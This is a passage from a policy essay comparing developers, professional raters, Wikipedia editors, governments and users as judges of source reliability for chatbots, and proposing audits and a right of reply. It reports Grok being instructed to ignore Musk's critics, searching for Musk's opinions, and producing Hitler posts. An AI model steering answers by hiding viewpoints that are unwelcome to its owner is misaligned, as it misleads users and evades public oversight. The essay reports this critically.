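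To test whether reliability ratings merely reflect the raters' professional prejudices, researchers need judges from other backgrounds. One team asked 984 Americans how much they trusted various news sites. The respondents trusted mainstream outlets much more than hyperpartisan or fake ones, and their ratings correlated highly with those of professional fact-checkers, which makes the professional ratings hard to dismiss as prejudice. But it is easier to tell a national newspaper from a fake news site than to decide whether a left-leaning newspaper deserves a slightly higher score than a right-leaning one. People usually argue about the second question, and the study is much weaker evidence on it. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) takes a more direct approach by comparing the criteria of professional journalists with those of laypeople across the political spectrum in two countries.

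Choosing which raters to include can also build in a shared outlook. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines lists of ratings from raters that meet three criteria. They must have explicitly committed to nonpartisanship, there must be no evidence that they broke that commitment, and other reputable sources must have used their ratings. Science Feedback's examples of reputable sources include peer-reviewed research and newspapers of record, so newspapers help decide who is qualified to rate newspapers. The largest of its lists covers 11,519 sites, one fewer than Lin and colleagues' composite, and is very likely the same list. If Science Feedback also includes any of the six sets combined in that composite, it counts them twice.

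Even a perfect score for each outlet would not show how its reliability varies by subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues, who used Lin and colleagues' scores in their tests, point out that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about movies, and that nobody has large-scale ratings by both source and subject. Professional rating would fail worst if all the raters shared a mistake about a story that only a low-rated outlet got right, because a chatbot that filtered by rating would exclude that outlet's report.

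### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's list of "perennial sources" shows how volunteers can rate sources in public. When editors repeatedly disagree about an outlet, they discuss it on a noticeboard, sometimes through a formal request for comment that typically stays open for about a month. An experienced editor then closes the discussion and summarizes the consensus, which is supposed to depend on the strength of the arguments rather than the number of votes. The list places the outlet in one of several categories, from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted", and links to the discussions. An outlet can have different ratings for different subjects, and one that isn't on the list may be missing because editors never argued about it.

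Anyone can read why the editors distrust a source, see which accounts argued against it, and ask them to reconsider when there is new evidence. No chatbot developer offers anything comparable for its own list of blocked sites.

The process also produces decisions that many people reject. In 2017 Wikipedia editors voted to treat the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, as generally unreliable, and the newspaper protested. In 2024 they gave the Anti-Defamation League, a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, the same rating on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and the League objected strongly. Larry Sanger, who cofounded Wikipedia and is now one of its best-known critics, has called for abolishing its source blacklists, which he argues shut out conservative outlets in particular.

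The more serious problem is who takes part. The rating of an outlet with millions of readers may be settled by a few dozen editors who had the time and patience for a month of argument. If people with one outlook are more willing to do this, the list will drift toward their view, even if every discussion is polite and follows the rules. That would be bad enough for an encyclopedia, but if chatbot developers adopted the list, the same few dozen people would affect a great many answers, and organized groups would have a much stronger reason to join in.

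### Governments

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

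The White House budget office followed in December 2025 with guidance telling agencies to write both principles into their contracts, collect basic documentation from vendors and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts. The order covers only what the government buys, and neither document lists approved or forbidden outlets.

The first principle is a good one, and a government that buys chatbots is entitled to ask how they work. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and has no example from the right. Federal agencies would also judge compliance, including whether a chatbot is "truthful" about disputes in which the administration is a party. If a chatbot gave estimates of the deaths from the USAID cuts, an official could see the answer as honest about uncertainty or as partisan, and the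 vendor could lose a contract if the official saw it as partisan. A cautious vendor might then remove the estimates without being asked.

China regulates sources much more directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on data from lawful sources. A 2024 technical document turned this into a procedure in which a developer must sample a source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful information. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

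The procedure screens out some material that most developers would want to avoid, such as incitement to violence, and its numerical threshold is clearer than anything in the American order. But the forbidden categories include content that harms the national image or incites people to subvert the state. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper and finds 60 that criticize the Communist Party in forbidden ways. That 6% is over the threshold, so the developer has to drop the whole newspaper, including the other 940 articles about football, earthquakes and interest rates. The procedure rejects the 60 articles for their conclusions, then rejects the rest because of who published them. Newspapers that never criticize the party pass easily, however inaccurate they are on other subjects.

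Of the possible judges of which sources are reliable, a government could do the most harm, because it can make every developer exclude the same sources. When xAI told Grok to ignore some of Musk's critics, people could still compare Grok's answers with ChatGPT's.

### Users

The remaining option is to let people choose their own sources. xAI already lets programmers limit a search to up to five sites, and a developer could easily give ordinary users a longer list with simple controls. Someone who distrusts the BBC could leave it out without affecting anyone else's answers.

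Developers may not want to let users choose which sources a chatbot trusts. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) argues that social media platforms are unlikely to let people filter by the sources they trust unless activists or legislators push them, because giving up control over content can reduce revenue. Users can install a browser extension without the platform's cooperation. With a chatbot, however, an extension could only add labels to the finished answer, not change which pages the model had read.

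People may also choose badly. Bhadani, Flammini and colleagues (2020) note that some people strongly prefer content that agrees with them. A user who believes in a white genocide in South Africa could pick five sites that promote the claim, and the chatbot would confirm it by citing those sites. Even a sensible list would often fail, because no five outlets cover everything. A user who chose three good American newspapers might get nothing about a clinic in South Sudan.

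Bhadani and colleagues propose treating a politically diverse audience as a sign of a site's quality. If a site attracts readers from both left and right, it probably offers them something besides agreement with their views. This method uses people's choices without letting each person build a private set of facts. But it would undervalue a careful specialist publication with a narrow readership. The researchers also tested it against experts' reliability ratings, so it can't settle whether the experts are right.

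Researchers surveyed 984 Americans and told half of them that their answers would inform how social media ranks news sites. These respondents still distinguished mainstream outlets from fake ones as well as the others did, which is some evidence that people would not use their influence to promote their own side. But no organized campaign was telling them how to answer, and a real system that affected the answers a billion people receive would attract several such campaigns.

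#### What chatbot users were asked

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the 299 American chatbot users in their survey, "How do you think a source's reliability should be determined?" The options were researchers, professional fact-checkers, tech companies, the government and ordinary users. They don't report the answers in their paper.

The tally needs careful reading in any case, because the survey's wording probably made researchers and fact-checkers look like the natural choice. Just before the question, the survey explained that the researchers measured reliability by averaging ratings from many organizations, and that this was "not a one-sided measure". The options also left out volunteer communities such as Wikipedia's.

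Survey respondents broadly supported giving reliable sources more weight, and neither Democrats nor Republicans differed significantly from independents. The survey doesn't show whether they would agree on which outlets are reliable.

### How each would have handled one instruction

A useful test for all five is the February 2025 instruction, because almost nobody defends it, including xAI.

| Who ranks the sources | What would probably have happened | What could still go wrong |
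|---|---|---|
| Developer | It took effect, and xAI removed it after users found it | Training could produce the same bias without a readable instruction |
| Professional raters | Nothing, since they score outlets and not conclusions | The developer could choose raters who dislike Musk's critics |
| Volunteer editors | Somebody would have had to propose it in public, and it would probably have failed | A persistent group could downgrade the critical outlets one at a time |
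| US government | It would have broken the neutrality rule, unless xAI disclosed it | Officials who work for Trump would judge a rule that protects Trump |
| Users | It would have affected only those who chose it | Some of Musk's admirers would choose it |

The US government's order was not yet in force in February 2025, and it wouldn't have covered the public version of Grok. Where the order does apply, vendors can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their judgments, for example by releasing the system prompt. A developer could therefore argue that it may keep such an instruction if the instruction is published, although the truth-seeking principle might still rule it out.

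OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules would both have forbidden the instruction. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, released that same month, endorsed people's freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", and the Spec it introduced classed selectively omitting viewpoints as a form of steering. But xAI's values also forbade the instruction, according to Babuschkin, and it still reached users. Rules about content do little if one person can change the prompt without anyone else approving or seeing the change.

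Developers, outside raters and users could share the decision. A developer could start from a composite of outside ratings, publish its reasons whenever it departs from them, and let users adjust the result. Governments could require developers to publish those reasons but have no say in the ranking. The raters' shared outlook would still be a problem, and a bigger one if every developer used the same composite. Developers should therefore be free to choose different raters, as long as they say which ones they use.

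### Publication, audits and a right of reply

Publishing the rules is the easiest remedy, but xAI's experience shows its limits. The public prompts gave outsiders the wording and dates of the rules, but not the names of the people who wrote or approved each line. They also omitted the line that xAI later blamed for the Hitler posts, and they couldn't have revealed that Grok tended to search for Musk's opinions.

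Dated versions make publication much more useful. Mowshowitz reviewed the October 2026 Spec using a document that marked every change from the previous version. He noticed, for instance, that OpenAI had moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to one that users can override. A developer could publish its list of excluded sites the same way, with the date and reason for each entry. Outsiders would then notice if the developer excluded an outlet the week after it criticized the company.

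Publishing a rule doesn't prove that the chatbot follows it, so somebody has to test the answers. An auditor looking for something like the February instruction could ask matched questions about Musk and about other technology executives whose false statements reporters have documented equally well. Suppose answers about the others cite a critical source 60% of the time and answers about Musk only 20%. Fifty questions in each group would be enough to detect this, since a 40-point gap is more than four times what chance typically produces. The auditor would need roughly 1,500 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. A small outside group could therefore catch a crude instruction in an afternoon, but detecting a slight tilt requires a large test and preferably access to the search logs.

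Auditors also need to be independent of the developer and to choose the questions themselves. An auditor who asks only about Musk will miss a bias about vaccines. If the developer knows the questions in advance, it can correct those answers and leave the rest unchanged.

A right of reply would let a rejected outlet, or a person a chatbot has described wrongly, ask for a correction and get a reasoned answer. Charlie Savage struggled to correct his Grokipedia entry, and the site later left thousands of suggestions unanswered, which shows that a button for suggesting corrections is not enough. A working system would need a deadline, a published decision and a reviewer other than the model that made the mistake.

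A right of reply would also need safeguards against professional complainants. Politicians, companies and billionaires have staff who can file objections continually, while the family of a child who died in South Sudan probably doesn't know that a chatbot has denied the death. If developers give way to whoever complains most, a right of reply will make chatbot answers favor the powerful. It would help to require evidence of a specific error and to publish each complaint with the complainant's name, with an exception for private individuals who have reason to fear retaliation.
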